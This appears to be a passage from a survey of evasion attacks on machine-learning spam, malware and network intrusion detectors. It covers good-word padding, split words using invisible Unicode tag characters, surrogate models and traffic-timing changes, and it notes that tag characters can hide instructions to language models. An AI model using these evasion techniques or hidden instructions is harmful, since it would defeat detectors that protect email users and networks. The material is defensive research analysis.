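For a linear filter, this means having no negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues trained such filters by setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. "Meeting" and "thanks" can no longer lower a message's spam score, so the filter flags any message that contains enough evidence of spam. The same idea works for a neural network if its layers have similar restrictions.

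Fleshman and colleagues tested their filters against an attacker who knew the model, its weights and its training data but could only add content. No spam message evaded the filter, because its design leaves no good words for the attacker to find. For malware, evasion fell to almost zero. Fleshman and colleagues expected accuracy on unaltered inputs to drop for most tasks, since the model loses half of its evidence. Jorgensen and colleagues had seen the same drop when they removed the innocent words from their split-term filter.

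Incer and colleagues measured this more carefully, on a collection of 1.1 million Windows programs from 2011 to 2014. They first identified which of an earlier detector's features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. A malware author can easily make a program open an extra file but may not be able to stop it opening one it needs. An attacker can also easily remove a trusted company's digital signature but would struggle to obtain one, so the researchers recorded a missing signature as the suspicious value. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, which left about half of the 200,000 features.

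They then trained a monotonic detector on the remaining features and compared it with an ordinary one that used all the features. For each of five dates, they trained both detectors on earlier scans and tested them on the scans that followed.

| Detector | Malware caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotonic, reduced features | 61.9% | 1.0% |

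Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. They recovered most of it by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one did. One combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and an attacker could not hide those programs with any change the researchers had classed as easy. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, and an attacker might still evade it.

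The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector catches in its original form. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of what is hard to change. They assumed, for example, that a malware author who uses a packer, a tool that conceals a program's contents, has a good reason to keep using it. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a detector from becoming less accurate over time. The monotonic version trained on scans up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first, but only 44% in June 2014, with more than four times as many false positives.

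Microsoft, which credits the idea of monotonic filters to Incer and colleagues, explains that they force an attacker to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones. That may be difficult in a program that needs those features to work, but in an email it can be as easy as misspelling "pills". Monotonic filters therefore work well against the good-word attacks of the 2000s but poorly against disguised spellings, unless normalisation restores the original word first.

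A detector's robustness also depends on how it measures its features. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are suitably transformed, but it warns that histograms usually break the guarantee. A histogram records each value's share of the total, so an attacker can add padding to lower the share of everything else. PAYL's byte frequencies have this problem, as does any spam filter that measures sales words as a percentage of the message instead of counting them.

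Monotonic detectors have resisted attackers who know about them. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested several on Android apps, including one like Incer and colleagues' design. Each of five kinds of attacker could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. One attacker knew the whole model and always chose the piece that would lower the app's score the most. None of the attackers evaded a monotonic detector, but these detectors often did considerably worse than ordinary ones on unaltered apps.

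Herzog and colleagues trace the weakness of ordinary detectors to addition. If a model adds up the evidence from every feature, enough harmless content can cancel out the malicious part. Their own detector, MalSets, examines each feature separately along many learned dimensions and keeps only the highest value in each. If φⱼ(s) is the value of feature s in dimension j, then an app S scores:

g(S) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · max over s in S of φⱼ(s), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

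Adding a feature cannot lower a maximum, so it cannot lower the score. Jorgensen and colleagues similarly judged the parts of an email separately, but without this guarantee. MalSets also processes the text of each feature with a language model, so it can handle features that didn't exist when it was trained. In the test period, 85% of the distinct features had not occurred in the training year. No attacker evaded MalSets, and Herzog and colleagues report that it matched the best ordinary detectors on unaltered apps. They did not test it on email or against attackers who remove or disguise content.

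### Neural spam filters under attack

Neural filters learn from the order and context of words as well as from the words themselves, so one might expect them to be harder to fool than naive Bayes. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six of them:

- an LSTM, which reads a message in sequence and keeps a memory of earlier words
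- an LSTM with attention, which learns which words to concentrate on
- a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of words
- a dense network, which connects every input to every unit in the next layer
- a small transformer, which compares all the words with each other
- DistilBERT, a compact transformer that had already learned from a large body of general text

The filters were trained on three public collections, and detailed results were published for one, Enron Spam, which has about 17,000 spam and 16,500 legitimate messages. None of the filters had special training against attacks.

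To choose which words to attack, they gave the LSTM filter one word at a time and recorded how spammy it rated each one. They selected 3% of the words and used the same selection against all six filters, which tested whether the attack transferred to the other five. They then replaced the selected words with a marker for unknown words, deleted them, substituted synonyms, or inserted random letters. The table shows the percentage of messages that each filter classified correctly.

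| Filter | No attack | Unknown word | Word deleted | Synonym | Letters inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 96.3 | 64.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 80.5 | 97.4 | 79.9 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 97.1 | 77.1 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 85.4 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 63.7 |

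A filter that gave every message the same label would be right about half the time, so 55% accuracy is close to useless. The attack transferred, most of all to DistilBERT, but DistilBERT's result depended heavily on how the researchers chose which words to replace. When they used either of two other methods to choose the words and replaced them with the unknown marker, DistilBERT still classified about 90% of messages correctly. The table is therefore weak evidence of which type of network is safest.

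These figures also don't show how much spam would reach an inbox. Hotoğlu and colleagues altered both spam and legitimate messages, although a spammer can alter only the spam, and accuracy combines the errors on both. Their separate error counts don't show it either, because the term "false positive" is used inconsistently. They define it as a legitimate message marked as spam, but then attribute a rise in false positives to spam that passed as legitimate.

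The most effective attacks may also have damaged the advertisement, because deleting the spammiest words from a message can remove the offer itself. The researchers didn't check whether people could still understand the altered messages. Replacing words with synonyms preserves the meaning best but had little effect, partly because many of the selected words had no synonym and stayed unchanged.

The researchers also tried a newer form of the good-word attack, adding a whole legitimate sentence to each spam message. Five filters still classified 91% to 98% of messages correctly, but the CNN got only 59% right. These results may not be fully reliable, because the published table has identical error counts for two filters under different attacks.

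Finally, they had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages and tested the filters on those. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly. The other five filters scored between 32% and 46%, worse than random guessing. The messages were unlike the Enron-era mail that the filters had learned from, and nobody had adjusted them to evade a filter, so the failure looks more like concept drift than evasion. Hotoğlu and colleagues credit DistilBERT's better result to its earlier training on general text.

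## Whether evasive network traffic works in practice, from 2018

Changing what a network intrusion detection system (NIDS) measures is harder than adding a word to a spam email, because many of these systems classify a connection by its flow record, a row of statistics about the packets that two computers exchanged. Since 2018, researchers have published many ways to edit these rows so that a detector accepts them. Far fewer have shown that an intruder could send traffic that produces the edited rows, and some doubt that such attacks are a realistic threat.

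### From a row of numbers back to packets

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort 13 common flow features by how much control an attacker has over them. The attacker sets the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Totals and rates are calculated from these. Debicha and colleagues treat the protocol, the port numbers and everything the victim sends back as beyond the attacker's control.

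In a hypothetical network flow, an intruder tries passwords on a server. The detector has learned to flag clients that send five packets per second but not those that send four.

| Feature | Original flow | Edited row | Half-second delay | Delay and two extra packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Packets sent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Bytes sent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
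| Packets received | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Bytes received | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,080 |
| Packets sent per second | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Packets received per second | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| All packets per second | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

In feature space, the attacker changes the packet rate to 4.0 per second and leaves the other features alone. No connection could produce that record, because ten packets in two seconds is five per second. With real traffic, the attacker has to spread the ten packets over 2.5 seconds, which also lowers two other rates. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the detector also treats slow replies as suspicious, the delay could raise the score instead of lowering it.

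Suppose the attacker must also send more data to evade the detector. The attacker adds two packets of 50 bytes, and the server acknowledges each with a packet of 40 bytes. The sending rate rises back to 4.8, so the attacker has to extend the flow to three seconds and check everything again. The added packets also change the server's replies, which the attacker doesn't directly control, so treating those replies as fixed, as Debicha and colleagues do, is only an approximation.

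Other features give attackers even less room to make changes. elShehaby and Matrawy note that an attacker cannot raise a yes/no flag that is already 1, or choose a protocol number that nobody has assigned. A flow with the same packets also can't last longer if all the gaps between them get shorter.

The traffic must also still work as an attack. The destination discards a packet if its header gives the wrong length, and changing the content of an SQL injection will probably stop it from working. Changing the timing is less disruptive, but if an attacker slows a flood of requests to the pace of ordinary browsing, a detector will probably accept it and the flood will no longer overwhelm its target. An edited row can therefore get past a detector because it no longer describes an attack.

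*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) notes that even lengthening a flow requires modifying the malware to wait between messages. For reasons like these, *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what real traffic can achieve. The overestimate was large for the PANDA attack, which largely stopped evading detection when researchers converted its output back into packets.

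### Early edits and later rules

The first attacks ignored most of this. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earliest, in which the attacker knew the whole model and could change every feature, including flags and categories. IDSGAN, published in 2018, used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other, to rewrite records of attacks in a dataset. It left unchanged the features that its designers considered essential to each type of attack, but it sent no traffic.

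*Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) compared three search methods for altering traffic records: a generative network, an evolutionary algorithm and a swarm algorithm. Altered records from all three fooled eleven kinds of model, as well as a combination of several models. This is good evidence that the weakness is not specific to one algorithm. However, intruders have no access to the records, so the results are weak evidence of what intruders could do.

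Later researchers wrote rules about which features an attack may change and recalculated any features that depend on those. Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) designed one such method, CPAD, for analysts who want to test their own detectors. CPAD changes a traffic record's most influential features first. After each change, it moves the record back to the nearest values the rules allow, and it relies on this step to keep the attack functional. Koungni and colleagues report that the resulting records evaded a deep-learning detector and kept the characteristics of four kinds of attack, including password guessing and denial of service. Their abstract doesn't mention live traffic. CPAD can be a useful test even if no outsider could repeat it, because analysts who own the detector can inspect its workings.

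*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) also assumes full knowledge of the target. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The attack adds noise to a genuine flow record, then has the model remove it, shifting some of the features at each step in the direction that most increases the detector's error. Removing the noise pulls the record back towards normal-looking data, so it should also get past a second detector that checks for tampered inputs.

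The following figures are for a simple neural network on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The first attack takes one step along the gradient, and the second makes the same kind of change within NetDiffuser. MANDA detects tampered inputs and removes suspicious records before the NIDS classifies the rest.

| NIDS accuracy | One-step attack | Same attack in NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 89.1% | 89.1% |
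| After the attack | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| After MANDA's filtering | 62.2% | 46.8% |

NetDiffuser does much less damage to an unprotected NIDS, but MANDA adds to that damage instead of repairing it. Kumar and colleagues report a success rate of 47% for this case, which is the relative fall in accuracy from 89.1% to 46.8%, not the share of attacks that got through. Their threat model also includes making harmless traffic look malicious, and accuracy combines both kinds of error.

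They generated records from three public datasets and did not report sending any traffic. To judge whether the records were valid, they measured how closely the altered data resembled the original and inspected some records by hand. These checks can reveal absurd values but can't show whether a flow would still carry out an attack.

NetDiffuser changes features that correlate only weakly with the others, but an attacker may not control those features. One example Kumar and colleagues give is the size of the smallest packet sent in reply, which the victim's computer determines.

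### An attacker with a stand-in network

Debicha and colleagues tried to design an attack that requires no inside knowledge. Their hypothetical attacker studies a network of connected household or industrial devices from public information, buys similar devices, records their traffic and trains a surrogate model. The attacker then changes only the duration and the number of packets and bytes sent.

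Their method moves each of these features towards its average in harmless traffic. If x is the original value, m the harmless average, t the number of the current round and c a small constant, the new value is:

x′ = Project[x + c·t·(m − x)]

"Project" moves any impossible value to the nearest possible one. In the password example, if harmless flows last six seconds on average and c is 0.05, the first round lengthens the flow from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds. Each round changes every feature alone and then in combinations. The method stops as soon as the surrogate classifies the flow as harmless, or after ten rounds without success.

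Altering the flows of distributed denial-of-service attacks cut the share that a detector called XGBoost caught from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on another. The changes were small, with average differences in duration of about a second or less on the second dataset. Averaged over four surrogates, the four detectors in the study still caught between 49% and 64% of the altered flows. Adding a layer of 13 small detectors, one for each feature, raised those averages to between 60% and 74%.

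So the attack transfers about half the time, with no access to the target model. But the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in the scenario it represents, because Debicha and colleagues split each dataset in two and gave one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. The surrogate therefore learned from the same devices, staged attacks and laboratory as the target. An outsider who trained a surrogate on similar devices in another building would match the target less closely, and the study doesn't show how much less. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* similarly points out that two other attacks on traffic, which never query the target, need training data representative of the victim's network.

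Debicha and colleagues did not report sending the altered traffic either. Their rules are meant to keep an attack working, which is plausible for a one-second delay, but nobody tested this by running the altered attacks.

### Changing the command instead of the packets

A simpler approach avoids having to turn numbers back into packets. An intruder who controls a computer can run a different command on it and let the computer produce the packets. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, call this a host-space perturbation, which they define as any other set of operations, on the same computers and with the same privileges, that achieves the same goal. For example, an intruder who wants to know which services a machine offers could scan it more slowly or use another scanning program.

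The packets are valid because a real program sent them to a real machine. The attacker doesn't need a feature vector, gradient or surrogate model, only a suspicion that the detector recognizes the usual way of running the attack. But the new command isn't guaranteed to look more benign than the old one.

Verkerken and colleagues searched 316 papers for earlier tests of this kind. They examined 201 closely and found none in which the attacker evaded a detector by running different commands. Nearly all the attacks altered previously recorded data. Only 12 of the 201 papers involved collecting new data from a real network.

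They object even to adding bytes to recorded packets, though this sounds realistic. Larger packets use more of the network's capacity, which can change when other packets arrive, or whether they arrive. An edited recording doesn't include these effects. The attacker may also be unable to pad a particular packet, especially if the program encrypts its traffic.

For their own test, they used a well-known program that guesses passwords for remote logins. They trained five kinds of detector on the program's traffic, then switched one on/off option by changing a single character in the command and ran the program again. Before the change, the detectors caught nearly every malicious flow and raised almost no false alarms. The table shows the share of malicious flows they caught afterwards.

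| Detector | 2017 dataset, trained on this attack | 2017 dataset, trained on all attacks | 2018 dataset | Home network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49% |
| Deep neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, detected the changed version of this attack well when it had trained on this attack alone. After training on every attack in the 2017 dataset, it missed almost all of the changed traffic. The more varied training data did not help because it lacked the kind of variation needed to detect the change.

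Neither dataset used for the first three columns contains the changed attack, so Verkerken and colleagues generated it with a network simulator. A detector might have missed those flows because the simulated network differed from the recorded one. The last column largely removes this doubt, because the researchers ran both versions of the attack from the same laptop against the same server, on a home network with more than 35 active devices. They also tested the detectors on a second, larger recording of harmless traffic, and false alarms stayed close to zero.

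They then reversed the test, training on the second setting and attacking with the first. The support vector machine and the neural network still caught every attack, while the three detectors built from decision trees caught none. An attacker could not have known in advance which direction would work against which detector.

This is the best evidence that evasion works with real traffic, because the researchers ran an actual attack program and did not have to argue that an altered record was still an attack. However, they built the detectors themselves and trained each one on a single version of the attack. A defender could fix this particular gap by adding the second version to the training data. It is harder to determine how many more such options exist, since a typical attack program has dozens of settings and there are usually several programs for the same job.

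One could also object that this is a failure to generalise and has little to do with evasion, because nobody calculated the change to fool the detectors and an intruder might have switched the option for some other reason. Verkerken and colleagues reply that the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who gets in.

### What an outsider would need

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that most published attacks on intrusion detectors could not happen outside a laboratory. They set out the argument as an attack tree, a diagram that starts from the attacker's goal and splits it repeatedly into the things the attacker would need. At some points any one branch is enough, and at others the attacker needs all of them.

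The first split is between attacks that change features and attacks that change packets. To change features, the attacker needs access to the feature vector inside the defender's software, up-to-date knowledge of the model, and knowledge of which features can change. elShehaby and Matrawy consider the need for access enough to rule out feature changes by outsiders.

Packets are easier to alter than features because the attacker sends them. But the attacker must keep both the connection and the attack working, handle the side effects, and work out which packets will produce the desired features. That last step has most of the same requirements as altering features directly, since the attacker has to know which features the detector computes and how it scales them before passing them to the model. Outsiders can only guess at this. A defender can make the guess less useful by picking features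 that are hard to change through traffic, as *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) proposes.

Attackers would benefit from knowing whether their traffic was detected, but a NIDS sends its alerts to the defenders. Some studies get around this by assuming that the attacker has already broken into the NIDS and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy question why such an attacker would need gradients, since they could try variations until one passed. They add that defending against someone with that much access is no longer a machine-learning problem.

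The tree is a useful inventory, but it marks requirements as questionable without estimating how often an attacker could meet them. It also assumes that an attacker who changes packets starts with the desired features and works backwards. The attacker in Verkerken and colleagues' experiment did not work this way, so most of the requirements in the packet branch did not apply.

### Three attacks that come close

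elShehaby and Matrawy searched the literature from 2022 onwards for attacks that pass their own test. The attacker must know nothing about the model's internals, must alter traffic instead of features, and must keep both the connection and the attack working. They discuss three examples and find a catch in each.

In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added 1 to 100 random bytes to packets without any knowledge of the detector. They started from recorded attacks on an organisation with more than 300 computers and tested 48 detectors, over periods of eight days and four years. The padding could lower detection when the detectors were out of date, but some of it raised detection instead. elShehaby and Matrawy object that an attacker without feedback can't tell which will happen.

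This matters more to an intruder than to a spammer. A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter blocks one of a million messages, but a single alert may lead an analyst to the computer the intruder has taken over.

**Side channels.** In an attack published by Ennaji and colleagues in 2025, the attacker watches response times, dropped packets and processor use for signs of what the detector is doing, and gradually alters packet lengths and timing. These signs also depend on how busy the network is and what hardware it runs on. The attack takes a lot of computation and requires long access to the network, which gives defenders more time to notice. A NIDS that works from a copy of the traffic doesn't slow the original packets, so response times reveal little about it, and an outsider could rarely see its processor use.

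Adv-Bot, an attack published by Debicha and colleagues in 2023, trains a surrogate model on traffic captured by infected computers, then changes timing, packet counts and packet sizes. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the experiment gave the attacker labelled data equal to half of the target's training set, and that nobody could collect this by listening to a few infected machines. The 2026 attack on connected devices relies on a similarly generous data split.

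They still think all three attacks could do serious harm. They consider blind changes the most practical because these require no knowledge or feedback and very little work. This view fits the argument of the 2022 position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

### A detector that retrains every day

elShehaby and Matrawy also ran an experiment on a problem that most attack papers leave out. Planning an attack takes time, and the detector may have changed by the time the attacker is ready.

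They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated company traffic and staged attacks, divided into days, and cleaned it because it has known errors. They built three detectors: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. They retrained each one daily on a random sample from all the days so far, so that it learned about new traffic without forgetting the old. The retraining data contained no traffic altered to evade the detectors.

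The attacker had complete knowledge of each detector as it stood on the first day and changed the features directly. elShehaby and Matrawy gave the attacker these unrealistic advantages on purpose. If plain retraining could blunt such an attack, they reasoned, it should do at least as well against a weaker one. They tried a one-step gradient attack and two that take many small steps, and applied them to harmless and malicious records alike. These are the results for one of the many-step attacks, called PGD:

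| Detector | Measure | No attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Neural network | Attacks caught | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Convolutional network | Attacks caught | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
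| Support vector machine | Attacks caught | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the attacker's knowledge was one day old, every detector stayed above 90% accuracy against every attack. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that a gradient attack pushes a record just across the model's boundary between harmless and malicious traffic. When retraining moves that boundary, the push no longer points in the right direction.

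The neural network recovered to 94.6% accuracy but still missed about one attack in ten, and about one in seven the next day. It had missed none when the records were unchanged. The convolutional network was never easy to evade. Even an attacker with current knowledge got only 8% of attacks past it, and most of its fall in accuracy came from harmless traffic that it now flagged. These false alarms don't help an intruder, except perhaps by overwhelming the analysts.

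The experiment covered only three days of one dataset. The staged attacks in that dataset differ from day to day, so retraining may have moved the boundaries further than a day of ordinary traffic would. The experiment also didn't test an attacker who learns the model again after each update. An attacker who could obtain the complete model one day might well obtain it the next, and the results would then match the column for current knowledge. The defence works only if learning the model takes longer than replacing it. Lowd and Meek described the same race between attackers and retraining for spam filters.

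It is also odd that one day of retraining did so much. Debicha and colleagues' altered flows got past about half the time even when the target used a different algorithm and had trained on different records, which should be a bigger change than a day's update. The likely reason is that a gradient attack exploits the exact position of one model's boundary, whereas Debicha and colleagues move a flow towards the average of harmless traffic, which most models would place on the harmless side. If so, retraining is a weaker defence against imitation than these figures suggest. elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, which don't depend on the model.

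### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack on machine learning. If it means calculating a change from a model, the evidence so far favours elShehaby and Matrawy. No study that calculated a change also sent the resulting traffic past a detector the attacker could not inspect and confirmed that the attack had worked. If it includes any change of behaviour that gets an attack past a trained detector, the home-network experiment is a counterexample to the view that evasion is impractical. The evasion in that experiment needed no special knowledge, although the detectors were not commercial products and had been trained on only one version of the attack.

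The sides also disagree about what an outsider could learn about a network. A surrogate trained on half of the victim's own data is a good copy, but one trained on another network's traffic may be useless. No study described here measured how quickly an attack fails as that other network becomes less like the victim's.

A third difference is that retraining can spoil an attack calculated from an older model, but it doesn't help against a new version of a command until somebody has noticed and labelled it.

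The answers affect how defenders spend their money. elShehaby and Matrawy worry that unrealistic attacks lead to expensive defences that real detectors may not need. Defenders may also choose the wrong defence. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) tested attacks that edit the features of denial-of-service traffic from a testbed and attacks that alter the traffic itself. They question whether a detector trained on edited features is ready for altered traffic.

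A live trial could separate the two positions. One team would run a detector on a working network, fix its false positive rate at a level that analysts could tolerate, and retrain it on its normal schedule. A second team would control one ordinary computer on that network and have a definite goal, such as logging in to a particular server. It would see neither the detector's output nor any of its training data. The measure of success would be:

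live success rate = attempts that raise no alert and reach their goal / all attempts

If 80 of 100 attempts raise no alert but only 30 of those 80 end in a login, the success rate is 30%. Counting only the missing alerts would give 80%.

The second team would compare four versions of the attack, with the same time to prepare each: one unaltered, one with random changes to its commands, one with changes planned on a surrogate built from outside data, and one with changes planned on a surrogate that the team rebuilds daily from what its own computer can observe. The trial would have to last for months and include several networks.

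If planned changes work clearly better than random ones, the published attacks are a practical threat, and the daily surrogate would show whether retraining limits them. If planned and random changes work equally well and both do better than the unaltered attack, evasion is practical but planning the changes adds nothing, and defenders should focus on covering more versions of each attack. If neither does better than the unaltered attack, elShehaby and Matrawy are right about the networks in the trial.

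## What attackers have done to deployed email filters since the mid-2010s

Spammers attack mail providers' filters every day, so providers can study evasion attacks without staging them. A few companies have published what they found. Unlike most of the experiments on network traffic, their accounts concern working filters. But the accounts are selective, because each company decides which cases to make public and can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed.

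### A part of the message that nobody saw

An email can have several parts, such as plain text, a formatted version of the same text and attachments. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who had noticed that if the same multipart attachment appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added an invisible first part containing many reputable domains, hoping they would make the filter less likely to classify the message as spam.

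This is a good-word attack that uses domains instead of words. Because the padding is hidden, spammers can add as much as they like without cluttering the advertisement. They also didn't need to know the filter's weights. Anyone with a Gmail account could discover the display rule by sending themselves a few messages, and could safely guess that a filter would trust mail containing well-known domains.

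Ptacek and Newsham would have called this insertion, because the filter read data that the recipient never saw. The reverse also happens. Proofpoint (2020), which sells email filters, disclosed that attachments in messages with certain malformed structures could bypass its scanning and file-blocking rules and still reach the recipient. Proofpoint's other checks still applied, and the attachment could do harm only if the recipient opened it.

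The Gmail case is good evidence that spammers look for differences between what a filter reads and what a person sees. But Bursztein dates the trick only to "a few years back" and doesn't say how many messages used it or how many got through, so the case doesn't show how well it worked.

### Scores that came back with undelivered mail

A spammer usually learns at most whether a message arrived, but Proofpoint's Email Protection could also reveal how it had scored the message. It recorded details of the spam score in the message headers, technical lines that mail programs normally hide. If the recipient's address didn't exist, the filter might still pass the message to the customer's own mail server, which then returned it to the sender with the scores included.

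NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a way to evade Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker who collects enough of the filter's scores can train a copy of the scoring model, study it and write messages that get better scores. To build this surrogate model, the attacker only needs to send mail and read the scores that come back, without access to Proofpoint's software or training data.

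Unlike in the Gmail case, the filter could be processing exactly the same message that the recipient read, but it leaked information to the sender. The case is weak evidence of a real attack because NIST's sources are a conference talk, published code and Proofpoint's own notices, and neither NIST nor Proofpoint reports that criminals used the method or says how many crafted messages got through.

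Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low. It says the copied score was an interim one that the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also had a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

The first point is weaker than it sounds. The copy is still useful to an attacker if wording that lowers the interim score also tends to lower the final one, just as Biggio and colleagues' surrogates were useful without matching their targets exactly. The newer engine is a better answer because its scoring differs from one recipient to the next, as Graham had recommended.

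Proofpoint recommended that customers configure the filter to check that a recipient exists before passing a message on. Customers could also stop adding the score headers, which Proofpoint said had no effect on filtering.

### An invisible character inside "funding"

In September 2026 Microsoft published a much fuller account of a phishing campaign that had run through its filters that year. The senders offered business loans and lines of credit, and used an invisible character to hide their sales words from filters.

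Unicode includes "tag" characters that were once meant for marking the language of a text. Most programs display nothing for them. They became well known in 2025 because they can hide instructions to language models, and Microsoft had written a signature to detect such instructions in email. The first version often matched harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis contain tag characters. After Microsoft excluded them, most of the remaining matches came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers running tests.

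On Sunday, 8 February 2026, the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The campaign paused every weekend, but the count had also been low throughout the previous week, so the increase was a new wave of mail rather than the usual rise after a weekend.

Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found that the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", but found no hidden instructions. Weekday volumes in the first phase ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million messages, peaking on 26 February. They had fallen by roughly 80% by late March and fell sharply again after 15 May, with low volumes continuing into June.

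The senders had also prepared for filters that don't analyze words. On the first day they used 148 domains with names made from a small set of words like "capital", "boost" and "funding". The busiest domain accounted for about 30,000 matches, so blocking it would have removed only about 2% of that day's mail. They sent the messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform that replaces links with links to its own tracking domains. Blocking those domains would also have blocked ordinary newsletters.

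ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that the invisible characters do not change the results of its own content checks, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious. If the characters already made no difference to the results in February, the sales pitch would have passed those checks without any disguise.

### What a split word does to a filter

The invisible character splits the word "funding" so that a keyword rule no longer matches it. Spammers had previously split "free" with HTML comments, and had used other invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, for the same purpose. According to Microsoft, only the choice of character and the scale of the campaign were new.

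Microsoft thinks the senders had more to gain from confusing learned filters, which often divide text into tokens (whole words or common fragments of words). "Funding" may be a single token that appeared in thousands of loan offers in the model's training data. Splitting the word may turn it into "fun", an unknown symbol and "ding", a combination the model has learned nothing about.

An invented example shows how this could help a spammer, but only at first. A word-counting filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones, and it treats the invisible character as a word. Its weights are log-odds, as in the pills example. Recipients later report 500 messages with the split word, and the filter retrains.

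| Token | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Weight | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funding | 400 | 20 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| fun | 100 | 300 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| ding | 10 | 10 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| invisible character | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Before retraining, the disguise turns the word from a strong sign of spam (3.0) into a mild sign of legitimate mail (−1.1). After retraining, the three pieces add up to 10.7, far more than the plain word's 3.0. Naive Bayes exaggerates the increase by counting the same evidence three times, but the disguised word does become a stronger sign of spam, as Graham saw with "V1agra". Microsoft recommends treating tag characters outside those three flags as a strong warning sign, since almost no legitimate mail contains them.

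None of this happens if the filter normalises the text by removing invisible characters before processing it. Microsoft advises other operators to test whether their filters do this.

### Whether the trick worked

According to Microsoft, parts of its filter that didn't depend on spotting the characters caught over 99% of the messages. These parts include checks on the reputation of senders and links, authentication checks, brand-impersonation detectors and machine-learning classifiers.

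That is Microsoft's own figure, from an article that also promotes its product. Even if accurate, it doesn't show that the disguise failed, because Microsoft did not compare the messages with undisguised copies. The text classifiers may have missed many messages that the reputation checks caught. One percent of the peak day's mail would still be about 24,000 messages, though Microsoft doesn't say how many reached an inbox. The figure covers only Microsoft's customers, and other filters may have done better or worse.

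The security company Fortra had documented the campaign before it used tag characters, and Microsoft observed that it continued after dropping them, so the fall after 15 May may not have been a success for the defenders. The senders may have stopped using the characters because filters had learned to recognise them, or because the characters had never made much difference. The senders kept using them for three months, which is slight evidence that they helped, but a script can insert a character with almost no effort, so the senders had little reason to check.

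The attackers seem to have needed to know only that filters look for financial words and that mail programs don't display tag characters. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that they had a copy of any filter or calculated where to put the characters.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that this is normal. Researchers have published thousands of papers on calculated attacks, but practitioners mostly meet attackers who guess. In slides from 2023, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues trace the paper to a seminar where people from industry kept making that point.

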